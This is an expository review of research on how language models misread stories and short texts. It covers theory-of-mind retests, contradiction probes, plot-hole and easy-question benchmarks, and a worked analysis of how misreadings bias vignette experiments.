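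The missed inference can't explain all of Ullman's results. In the story about the friend, readers are told that Sam believes her, so they don't need to infer anything from what Sam sees. GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate". It also got the question about Mark wrong, although Mark had moved the cat himself. These look like familiar-version errors. GPT-3.5 probably had both problems, while GPT-4's errors on the transparent container seem to come mostly from the missed inference.

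### Retests on newer models

Newer models may have seen Ullman's tests in training, so De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on the same changes. They report results on seven of the eight changes for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all with written reasoning.

The models answered most of the questions correctly. For example, they answered that someone who puts toys in a shoebox will not expect to find shoes there, regardless of its label, and that a person can learn about a move from a phone call. They also did well when the shoebox was transparent. GPT-5 got no credit for one question about which way a driver who can't read will turn at a signpost, but the story doesn't give enough information to determine the answer.

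Two changes to the story about a moved object still caused failures. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is at school. In the other, Adu puts the flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. The researchers' expected answer was that Adu would notice the flower when he came back into the room. GPT-5 got half credit for the first story, and the other models got none. No model got any credit for the second.

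Claude's summary of its reasoning about the flower on the suitcase describes the story as "a classic false belief task". The summary correctly lists who did what, including that Adu was away when Lin moved the flower. It then concludes that Adu will look on the chest, without considering that the flower is in plain view.

De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene, which would be a missed inference. The overall pattern supports this explanation. Both remaining failures depend on what someone would see on entering a room, while the stories about labels and phone calls, which GPT-3.5 got wrong, now cause few errors. But Claude's remark suggests that the resemblance to the famous test also contributed, perhaps by making it seem unnecessary to look for anything unusual.

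However, the answer key for the two flower stories is questionable. In both stories, Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", and unlike Ullman's version with the cat on the box, neither mentions that he looks around. A reader could reasonably take the question to mean where Adu will go first, before he notices anything. Each change also had only one story, so these results are much weaker evidence than those from the riddles.

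Some other recent results are more favourable. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, published in 2026, include a test of five OpenAI models on a false-belief story in which the containers change places. GPT-5 put almost all its probability on the container where the character had left the object, but GPT-4o sometimes chose the one that had taken that container's place.

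Current models also do well on new belief stories without a twist. For *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model write stories based on an established set of tests for children, and people then checked them. Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly in 98% of the belief stories, GPT-5.4 in 96% and people in 84%. These scores make it hard to argue that models can only repeat belief stories they have memorised, although the new stories follow the design of the old tests.

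Evidence from inside two older open models also counts against pure memorisation. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied Qwen2.5 14B and, in less detail, Gemma 2 27B. They copied the output of individual attention heads, which are small components of the model, from one version of a story into another and measured how the answer changed. One group of heads in the middle layers responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world. A later group retrieved either the old location or the new one.

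Qwen used much the same middle group for stories about an outdated photograph and for short computer programs in which one list either keeps its old values or changes along with another. An internal signal taken from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than a signal from the belief stories did. A signal from the programs had about three-quarters of the belief signal's effect. On the photograph stories, a belief signal had 68% of the effect of a photograph signal. The remaining transfers between stories and programs had only 23% to 39% of the effect of a signal from the task being tested.

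The programs contain no people and no everyday language, so the model can't have been relying only on the wording of famous stories. But this mechanism appears to detect when a record of the world is out of date, whether that record is a belief, a photograph or a list, so it doesn't seem to be specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also do something that applies only to beliefs.

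A mechanism like this might explain the mistake about the flower on the suitcase. Adu missed the move, so his belief is out of date, and the model retrieves the old location. To get the answer the researchers expected, it would also have to infer that he updates his belief as soon as he walks in. This is a guess, because Sahin and colleagues didn't test stories of that kind.

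## Do models notice contradictions and unstated meaning?

Most of the tests so far check whether a model can state a definite fact, such as where an object is. Readers also have to notice things that nobody asks about. Suppose Ruth came home, opened the blue tin and gave her grandmother the slice that Anton had already eaten. A model might not detect the contradiction. It might detect the contradiction but not report it, for instance by remarking that this must be another slice and then rating the story as fully consistent. Or it might report a problem that isn't there, for instance by objecting that nobody keeps cake in a pantry. An experimenter who collects only a rating can't tell these failures apart.

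### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

A March 2026 study by de Langis and colleagues uses 25 matched pairs of stories. In one pair, Mary is either a health nut who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years or someone who never worries about her diet. Both versions then have her order a cheeseburger and fries. Psychologists had written 18 of the pairs for experiments on human readers, and the team wrote the other seven with help from Claude.

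The researchers tested six open models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two of the small ones reason in writing before they answer. The study included no frontier model, because its probes require access to a model's internal activity.

Each model rated the coherence of every story from 1 to 7 (fully coherent). The team combined three wordings of the instructions with ten layouts to make 30 prompts per story. They also trained probes to tell the two versions apart, either just after the cheeseburger sentence or at the end of the story.

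| Model | Average rating, coherent version | Average rating, incoherent version | Difference | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 84% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 | 96% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 | 85% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 | 85% | 60% |
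| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 | 80% | 68% |

The differences here are calculated from the average ratings, because some of the differences printed in the paper don't match its averages. The paper lists a difference of 1.66 points for Llama 3.1 70B, but the averages differ by 1.86. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lists 0.00, but the averages differ by 0.23. The preprint has the same errors. With either set of differences, the best model lowered its rating by less than two points, and three models hardly lowered theirs at all.

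Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent did not produce better results. When the models rated the stories' quality, no model's averages for the two versions differed by more than 0.39 points. Yet all six models assigned the cheeseburger sentence a lower probability after the description of a strict vegetarian, so the description did affect their predictions.

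The reasoning models also flagged problems where there were none. In one story, Bill does extra workouts before and after his walks. Qwen3 8B called this "a bit odd" because the walks might already be part of his exercise.

### What the internal signal shows

The probes had an easier task than the models. The researchers pointed the probes to the right sentence and trained them on labelled examples, while a model that rates a story has to find the problem itself. The probe results therefore don't establish that the models detected the contradiction and failed to report it. The gap between the probes and the models' responses is also smaller than it appears from the ratings. When de Langis and colleagues express both results as accuracy at telling the versions apart, the probes score 80% to 96% and the coherence responses 52% to 77%.

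The probes may not have detected contradiction, either. The team tested this with a third version of the stories that explains away the apparent contradiction. In Mary's story, her friend Joan has overheard people talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. A probe that detects contradiction should separate this version from the incoherent one. Even at each model's best layer, the probes did so only 41% to 64% of the time, compared with 80% to 92% for the original pairs.

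De Langis and colleagues suggest that the probes may instead detect unexpected events. If so, the probes should have distinguished the explained version from the plain one, in which ordering a cheeseburger is no surprise. They scored only 43% to 54% on that comparison. The order may be mildly surprising in the explained version, which would place that version between the other two, but there are too few stories to tell.

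Another suggestion is that models lose track of the contradiction by the end of the story, when they have to rate it. The researchers support this by noting that Llama 3.1 70B had both the best ratings and the best probe score at the end. But Qwen2.5 72B had the same probe score at the end, and its ratings differed by much less. Qwen3 8B had a far lower probe score than Qwen2.5 72B but a larger difference in ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the information may also remain at the earlier sentence, where the model can still retrieve it through attention. Liu and colleagues point out that probing studies such as this one don't establish whether models use the signal at all.

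The ratings are also hard to interpret because the examples don't meet the study's own definition of incoherence. De Langis and colleagues define a story as incoherent if no single consistent interpretation is possible, but Mary might have given up vegetarianism that morning. In another story, a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm, which does happen. The study has no human ratings, so people might also give such a story a 6. Still, a reader who noticed the problem should rate the incoherent version at least somewhat lower than the plain one.

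### Broken traits and broken settings

In 15 of the pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event conflicts with the setting, like the rain in the desert or a man who wears old faded jeans to a formal restaurant. Both the probes and the sentence probabilities generally responded more strongly to conflicts with the setting. De Langis and colleagues think the models rely on general knowledge about deserts and restaurants, whereas the fact that Mary is a vegetarian appears only in the story.

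This is plausible, though a model also needs general knowledge to see why a vegetarian wouldn't order a cheeseburger. Word associations could also contribute, since "rainstorm" is unlikely in any text about a desert. The researchers propose testing stories set in fantasy worlds with their own rules, where general knowledge would help less.

They also report that people show no such difference, but the evidence is weak. It comes from an earlier experiment in which people took an average of 1.97 seconds to read the critical sentence in the setting stories and 1.91 seconds in the trait stories. The researchers didn't make the relevant comparison, which is how much a contradiction slows people down in each kind of story, because the experiment had too little data.

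### Planted plot holes

Plot holes can give a test more definite right answers. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) planted them in old fairy tales, legends and other short stories. A model picked a fact from the opening and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original opening to the rewritten middle and end. One of the resulting stories begins on a "late October afternoon" but later has morning mist and blooming branches.

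At least three people checked each planted error, and 207 of about 300 stories passed. The test combined these with 207 unaltered stories, for a total of 414 stories averaging 731 words. The models had to decide whether each story contained a continuity error. For comparison, nine undergraduates studying English judged 50 of the stories. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published scores.

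| Reader | Flawed stories detected | Sound stories wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 64% | 12% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 31% | 76% |
| o1, medium effort | 42% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to reason first | 17% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students overall, but it missed fewer errors and raised more than twice as many false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo missed most of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost every story as flawed, so it would have ranked first on a test made up only of flawed stories.

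The models also had to identify the conflicting sentences. Sonnet flagged 83% of the flawed stories but identified the planted error in only 64%, and Llama identified it in 18%. Some correct verdicts were therefore probably based on errors that weren't in the story, much as models in the SCOP study gave right answers with the wrong supporting sentences.

Many false alarms were misreadings. In one story, Sonnet saw a contradiction when a character who had vowed not to try any suit more than once tried several different suits. Models also miscounted the surviving characters, treated magic in a fairy tale as an error, or failed to see that a character was bluffing. Ahuja and colleagues found that students rarely made such errors and more often overlooked a detail. But some alarms were justified. Human reviewers accepted eight of the 37 Sonnet objections to unaltered stories that they checked,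 and the researchers left those eight stories out of the final scores.

Models did worse on a second set of 200 longer fairy tales, which average 2,703 words. Sonnet wrongly flagged about 64% of the sound ones, roughly twice its rate on the short stories, and o1 detected only 29% of the flawed ones. On the score that also requires identifying the right sentences, o1 did best with 0.53, but a program that always answered "no error" would get 0.51. No people took the longer test, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to models. Within the shorter set, length had only a weak effect. Most vignettes are far shorter than any of these stories, even those in the shorter set, which average hundreds of words.

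Extra reasoning had mixed effects. On the shorter stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 66% to 73% with its thinking mode on, while o1 did no better at high reasoning effort than at low. On the longer stories, o3-mini at high effort reported contradictions in over 90% of the stories that had none.

A model might recognise the flawed stories by the style of the rewritten passages instead of by the contradiction. To check, the researchers replaced the unaltered stories with ones that a model had entirely rewritten. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as before, so style probably doesn't explain their results.

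Both did much worse when the sound stories were flawed ones that GPT-4o had tried to fix by adding an explanation for the error. Like the probes tested on Joan's mistake about Mary, they had trouble telling a real contradiction from an apparent one that the text explains. Nobody checked that GPT-4o's explanations worked, though, so some of those stories may still have been flawed.

Training on the task can help. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) reports gains from rewarding models for correct yes-or-no answers about these plot holes. Initial accuracy was only slightly above 50%.

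### False alarms and unreported flaws in newer models

The plot-hole study is from early 2025, and its models are out of date. More recent evidence comes from texts that aren't stories. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which models look for planted flaws in evaluations of climate policies. Claude Opus 4.8 caught every flaw that lay in what was written rather than in missing evidence. But it also assigned a medium or high risk to 18 of the 22 matching versions without the flaw. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same weakness with stories, but less severely.

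Models can also report too little. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 matched pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was impossible, and the prompt didn't warn of this. In one pair, a beam lies on a surface that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads should lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The impossible version includes a gauge reading that shows the end moved down by 2.84 mm. Models had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

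Three models' answers to the beam problem show the difference between detecting a flaw and reporting it:

| Model | What it did with the gauge reading | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Pointed out that it contradicted the calculation | Cannot solve |
| Fable 5.1 | Pointed out the contradiction, then ignored the reading and solved the rest | Solved |
| Sonnet 5 | Took it as proof that the end had stayed down | Solved |

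GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject the problem in 12 of their combined 90 replies. In all 12, the model described the flaw, and in 11 it went on to solve a corrected problem.

These models didn't hide anything, since anyone who read the full reply would find the flaw. But a program that recorded only the status would count the reply as a failure to notice it. A helpful engineer might even ignore a faulty gauge, provided they mentioned it.

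The answer options given to a model also matter. Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer of the sound ones.

Nobody has yet run the vegetarian stories on these newer models, but it is reasonable to guess that they would behave similarly. A model may mention that Mary was supposed to be a vegetarian, assume that she changed her mind, and give the story a 6.

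### An inference that GPT-4 would not commit to

A model can also withhold an inference it is able to make. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case in stories about a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

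In tests from April 2023, GPT-4 recognised that such a remark would hurt, but it scored well below people on the question about what the speaker knew. Almost all of GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's errors were replies that the story didn't give enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might consider several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely one but be too cautious to commit to it.

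They then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 chose "didn't know" every time, as the third explanation predicts. But that was the right answer to every question, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, in another it suggested that the speaker did, and in the third it gave no hint.

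GPT-4's answers changed with the version of the story, as people's did. In 42 of 90 neutral cases it replied that it couldn't tell, compared with only 6 of 90 faux pas cases. Llama 2 70B, which had outscored people on the original test, didn't distinguish the neutral stories from the ones in which the speaker probably knew. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its high score on the original test evidently came from a bias that happened to match the answer key.

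This is better evidence of an unreported inference than the probes provide, because GPT-4 gave the right answer itself once the question changed. Its original answer, "unclear", is also defensible. Lisa probably took the curtains for old ones, but she could have known they were new and been rude on purpose. It would be wrong to score that cautious answer as a failure to understand other minds. Strachan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training against unsupported claims caused the caution, though they couldn't test this.

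### What a story leaves unsaid

In the same study, GPT-4 did better than people at understanding short hints, which meant working out what a character wanted from an indirect remark like Anton's comment about the bakery. It also did better than people on irony. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints but not on irony, and Llama 2 70B did worse than people on both.

Results were different for longer fiction. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 25 stories from nine experienced writers. The stories had never appeared online, so no model could have seen them or any discussion of them. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories in the winter of 2023–24, and each writer rated the summaries of their own work from 1 to 4.

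The writers gave full marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. Llama was at a disadvantage because it could read the longer stories only in pieces. Many of the errors concerned what characters did or felt. In one story, the narrator dies on a mountain, which the text conveys with the words "The cold settled into me". In the summary, the narrator decided to stay at the summit. In another story, the narrator feels "warm in the cheeks" around a man called Arkady, and Claude missed the attraction.

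All three models scored lower on average on the ten stories with unreliable narrators, whose accounts a reader shouldn't take at face value. The signs of unreliability covered in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) include admitting to having been too drunk to remember and fitting a familiar unreliable type. In one of the writers' stories, a man who claims to want a "small, normal life" meets a woman who loves travelling and decides that she is just like him. GPT-4's summary stated that the two shared a desire for a simple life, which repeated the narrator's judgment even though the story gives the reader reason to doubt it.

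Some of these errors are plain misreadings, but others are harder to classify, because the writers knew what they had meant and a careful stranger might have missed some of it too. The study had no human-written summaries for comparison, and only one person judged each summary. The writers also praised some of the models' work. One said a summary contained analysis that "even I—the writer—hadn't done".

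Subbiah and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and Claude to rate the summaries on the same scale. Claude gave 85% of them full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. Claude's ratings barely correlated with the writers' (0.05). GPT-4's correlation was higher, at 0.37, but it gave full marks to 64% of its own summaries, 20 percentage points more than the writers did. Models that miss what a story implies will probably also miss when a summary omits or misstates it, which makes them poor judges of this kind of reading.

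Newer models still have difficulty with some kinds of hidden meaning. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) asked models to interpret allegories that represent historical events without mentioning them, as *Animal Farm* does with Stalin's Soviet Union. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the intended interpretation for 26% of the stories at first. The researchers then varied the information the model had about the author and the sort of reader it was supposed to be, and the figure rose to 73% under the most helpful conditions.

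Human readers use such information too, and somebody who knew nothing about George Orwell might take *Animal Farm* for a story about animals. A story with no named author may also fit several historical events equally well. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that Gemini misread three-quarters of the stories, because it had no reliable way to choose the event the researchers had in mind. Much of the improvement came from information outside the story.

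## Do newer models and written reasoning remove the errors?

Many of the errors in these experiments came from models that companies have since replaced, or from models that had to answer without reasoning in writing first. The strongest models of late 2026 make few mistakes on short, easy questions, but they sometimes answer a question correctly once and incorrectly when asked again. Written reasoning helps a lot with some kinds of questions and hardly at all with others.

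### Easy questions in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as wording, objects or layout.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score that counts a family only if the model answers each of its four questions correctly four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got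 80.5% on the stricter score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% and the weakest model got 18.6%. The top five all scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so their errors reflect inconsistency more than inability.

These scores probably understate how well the models do on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues started a family from a question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Human raters didn't score perfectly on the exam either. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8%, and that at least three of four raters had to answer each starting question correctly. The best models did better than the raters on a single try, even though this requirement removed the questions that people found hardest. The 90.8% is for one attempt, so it can't be compared with the 85.8%.

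Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main problems as misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Vignettes have no pictures, so the exam's 228 text-only questions are more relevant to reading. Visual errors can occur only on questions with pictures, so the text-only questions, which make up 42% of the exam, produced at most 27% of the wrong answers. If the same split applies to a model that is right 97% of the time overall, that model is right at least 98% of the time on text alone.

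Many of the text-only questions don't resemble stories, though. At least 24 of the 57 text-only families test arithmetic, following strict instructions or manipulating symbols. In the whole exam, only two families concern cause and effect or hypothetical events, and four concern commonsense and physical reasoning.

### What an average can hide

A model can average 97% in very different ways. It might be right 97% of the time on every question. Or it might always be right on 90% of the questions and be right 70% of the time on the rest. The chance of ten correct answers in a row on a randomly chosen question is quite different in the two cases:

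Errors spread evenly: 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%

Errors clustered: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Both of these models make about three errors per 100 questions, so one run through a test can't distinguish them. Over ten runs, each makes about 30 errors in 1,000 answers, but one model's errors are spread over more questions than the other's.

| Pattern of errors | Questions with at least one error, out of 100 | Questions with three or more errors |
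|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | About 26 | Fewer than 1 |
| Clustered | About 10 | About 6 |

A model could also average 97% by giving the same wrong answers to the same three questions out of 100 every time. Because its answers would never vary, someone without an answer key couldn't detect the errors by repeating the questions, but might by rewording them.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors seem much more clustered. If they were spread evenly, the model would give all 16 correct answers in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, so most of its errors must come from a small number of families.

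### SimpleBench

The SimpleBench test is closer to the stories in earlier experiments. It has over 200 multiple-choice text questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. Its designers wanted questions that were easy for people but hard for the models of the time. An older version of the SimpleBench website lists scores of 41.7% for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that Claude Fable had reached 81.9% by November 2026, compared with 83.7% for people.

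The title still describes people as ahead, but the remaining gap is about four questions in 200. The human score comes from nine people, who took only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The test can therefore no longer show whether people or the best models do better.

Newer models have closed most of the original gap. But each model's score is an average over five runs, so Fable could have scored 81.9% by missing the same fifth of the questions every time or by occasionally missing many more.

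### Walk or drive?

In early 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a place 50 metres away to get a car washed. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question clearly implies this without stating it, so "walk" is a misreading.

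In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once and then ten more times. The models had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. The test used each provider's default settings. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells access to models.

| Correct answers in ten tries | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok 4 |
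| 8 | GLM-5, Grok 4.1 (reasoning version) |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) and DeepSeek V3.2 (1) |
| 0 | 33 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, so newer models weren't always better. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with repetition, but the overall share of correct answers hardly changed, from 21% in the single run (11 of 53) to 20% in the ten runs (106 of 530). Repetition mainly changed which models looked reliable. Perplexity's Sonar was right in the single run and wrong in all ten later ones. Its reasons for the correct answer, that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution, had nothing to do with where the car was. GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time but right in six of the next ten runs.

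A polling company also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Random clicking may explain some of the errors but is unlikely to explain all of them, because 57% of the participants would have had to click at random to produce that many. Seven of the 53 models did better than the average person.

### Why models recommend walking

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines the error with a probability read-out. For each of seven models, the researchers calculated a score

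s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model finds "walk" more probable. Six models preferred "walk" on all six wordings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. A score of 2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as probable as "drive", and 13.8 makes it about a million times as probable. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, which preferred "drive" on all six. In Wunderlich's test, the same model answered "walk" nine times out of ten. The two tests used different wordings and distances, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is another case where a read-out and a model's answers point in opposite directions.

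The researchers then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the matter. A reader who understood the question would choose "drive" for the car wash at any distance, but distance affected the models' scores in much the same way for both trips. The need to bring the car lowered every model's preference for walking by a roughly constant amount. The models evidently treated that need as one factor to weigh against the short distance, when it should have settled the question. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that an explicit detail, here the distance, outweighs an unstated requirement.

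Some of the written answers show the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose "walk". In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of four models, two said "drive", but GPT-5.5 recommended walking and mentioned the need for the car only as a possible exception. In a larger poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. GPT-5.5 dates from the first half of 2026, and its successors may well do better. But people have discussed the question so widely that later models may have learned the answer in training, which would make a correct reply weak evidence of careful reading.

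Failing a single question, such as the car wash one, doesn't prove that AI isn't very intelligent, although many sceptics took it that way, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. Passing it doesn't show much either, since Claude Opus 4.6 answered it correctly every time but had the lowest score of nine models on the altered riddles.

### Answers with and without written reasoning

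The best evidence on written reasoning comes from comparing closely related versions of a model, or the same model at two settings. The table includes results from the earlier experiments on sentences and plot holes.

| Task | Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-wash question | Grok 4.1 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Car-wash question | Kimi K2 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Sentences that mislead people | GPT-5 | 67% | 89% |
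| Plot holes in shorter stories | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 73% |

Grok's gain is too large to be luck, but Kimi's could easily be. GPT-5 gained mainly on garden-path sentences. The smallest Qwen3 model got worse at the misleading sentences with its thinking mode on, so a model probably needs some level of ability before it can benefit from written reasoning.

Reasoning seems to help most when a model can write down a step that it would otherwise skip. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did this when they tracked repeated changes. With the car wash, the missing step is to state what the trip is for. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received instructions based on STAR, a job interview technique that covers the situation, task, action and result in that order. With these instructions alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 tries.

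The benefit disappeared when the researchers put the same instructions inside a longer prompt from a working product. Sonnet recommended driving in none of 20 tries with one version of the prompt and in six of 20 with another. In the second version, only two of the six correct replies mentioned that the car had to be there, while five other replies mentioned it but didn't recommend driving. Telling a model to reason therefore doesn't guarantee that its reply will mention the relevant fact, or that its recommendation will fit that fact.

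Claude's reasoning about the flower on the suitcase had a similar gap. Reasoning is also of limited use if the model starts from a wrong observation. For example, a model that has miscounted the mugs in a picture can reason correctly from there and still give the wrong number. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved results far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic tasks.

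A model that reasons at length may still raise many false alarms when asked to look for faults, as o3-mini did on the longer set of plot-hole stories. The results for the vegetarian stories are harder to interpret because the two reasoning models also differed from the others in their training.

For several kinds of error, these experiments don't compare results with and without written reasoning. The riddle study ran with reasoning switched off or at default settings, so it doesn't show how often models would still answer the familiar version of a riddle if they first reasoned about how the two versions differ. The models that treated "was running" like "ran" had no thinking mode, and neither did the ones that summarised the writers' unpublished stories. SimpleBench doesn't provide the comparison either, because its standard prompt already encourages models to reason in writing.

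Written reasoning might well correct many of the riddle errors, since a model that restates the riddle has another chance to notice that the lion has gone hungry for only three days. It seems less likely to help with a narrator's unstated feelings, because a reader has to pick up the hint before reasoning about it.

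## How do misreadings distort experiments on models?

The best models of late 2026 rarely misread a short text, but experimenters can't assume that the remaining errors cancel out. Many experiments with vignettes compare a model's answers to two versions of a story and treat the difference as evidence of what the model values or can do. If the model misreads one version more often than the other, the misreadings alter that difference, and the experimenter may not be able to tell why from the results. For example, GPT-4's wrong answers about transparent containers could be mistaken for an inability to understand minds, but most of them disappeared once the story stated that the character recognised what was inside.

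### How misreading shrinks an effect

Suppose Tomas sprays his hedge and the neighbour's dog falls ill. In one version of the story he knew the spray was poisonous to dogs, and in the other he did not. A researcher asks a model many times whether Tomas is to blame. When the model reads the story correctly, it blames him 80% of the time if he knew and 20% if he did not. His knowledge therefore raises the rate of blame by 60 percentage points.

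Now suppose that the model sometimes mistakes one version for the other. Perhaps the story conveys what Tomas knew only by mentioning that he had read the warning on the bottle, and the model overlooks this. If it makes the mistake in a share *m* of its readings, it answers those as if they belonged to the other version and answers the rest, a share of 1 − *m*, as it normally would. The researcher then observes

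observed rate = (1 − m) × true rate + m × true rate for the other version

If the model misreads 25% of the "knew" stories and 5% of the "did not know" stories, the results are:

Knew: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

Did not know: 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%

The 60-point effect has shrunk to 42 points. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a general rule:

observed effect = (1 − m₁ − m₂) × true effect

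Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of each version that the model misreads. In the example, the bracket is 1 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.70, and 70% of 60 is 42. If the shares add to 100%, the effect vanishes. This would happen if the model always overlooked the warning and so read both versions as "did not know". If the shares add to more than 100%, the effect reverses.

Repeating the experiment doesn't solve the problem, because even ten thousand runs would only give a very precise estimate of the 42-point effect, without providing any information about the 60-point one.

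The rule assumes that a model that misreads one version answers as it would for the other. But the model might arrive at a third reading, for example that Tomas meant to poison the dog. If it read 25% of the "knew" stories this way and always blamed him in those cases, the observed rate would rise to 85%. Misreading can therefore also exaggerate an effect, though confusing the two versions can only shrink or reverse it.

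### The same values with different results

The table compares three invented models. Models A and B have the same values, meaning they would give the same answers if both read every story correctly. Model C has different values but reads perfectly.

| Model | True rates (knew, did not know) | Share misread (knew, did not know) | Observed rates | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 20% | 0%, 0% | 80%, 20% | 60 points |
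| B | 80%, 20% | 25%, 5% | 65%, 23% | 42 points |
| C | 65%, 23% | 0%, 0% | 65%, 23% | 42 points |

A researcher who saw only the observed rates would wrongly conclude that B cares less than A about what people know, and that B and C judge alike. Comparisons with people have the same problem, because people also misread stories. A model that reads better than the human participants would show a larger effect than they do, even if it shared their values.

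### An effect from an irrelevant detail

Misreading can also produce an effect where none exists. Take two stories in which Tomas did not know about the poison. One of them adds that his sister, a vet, phoned about dinner while he was spraying. Her job has no bearing on what he knew, but suppose it leads the model to assume in 30% of its readings that she warned him. If the model always reads the other story correctly, the rates are:

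With the phone call: 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 80% = 38%

Without it: 20%

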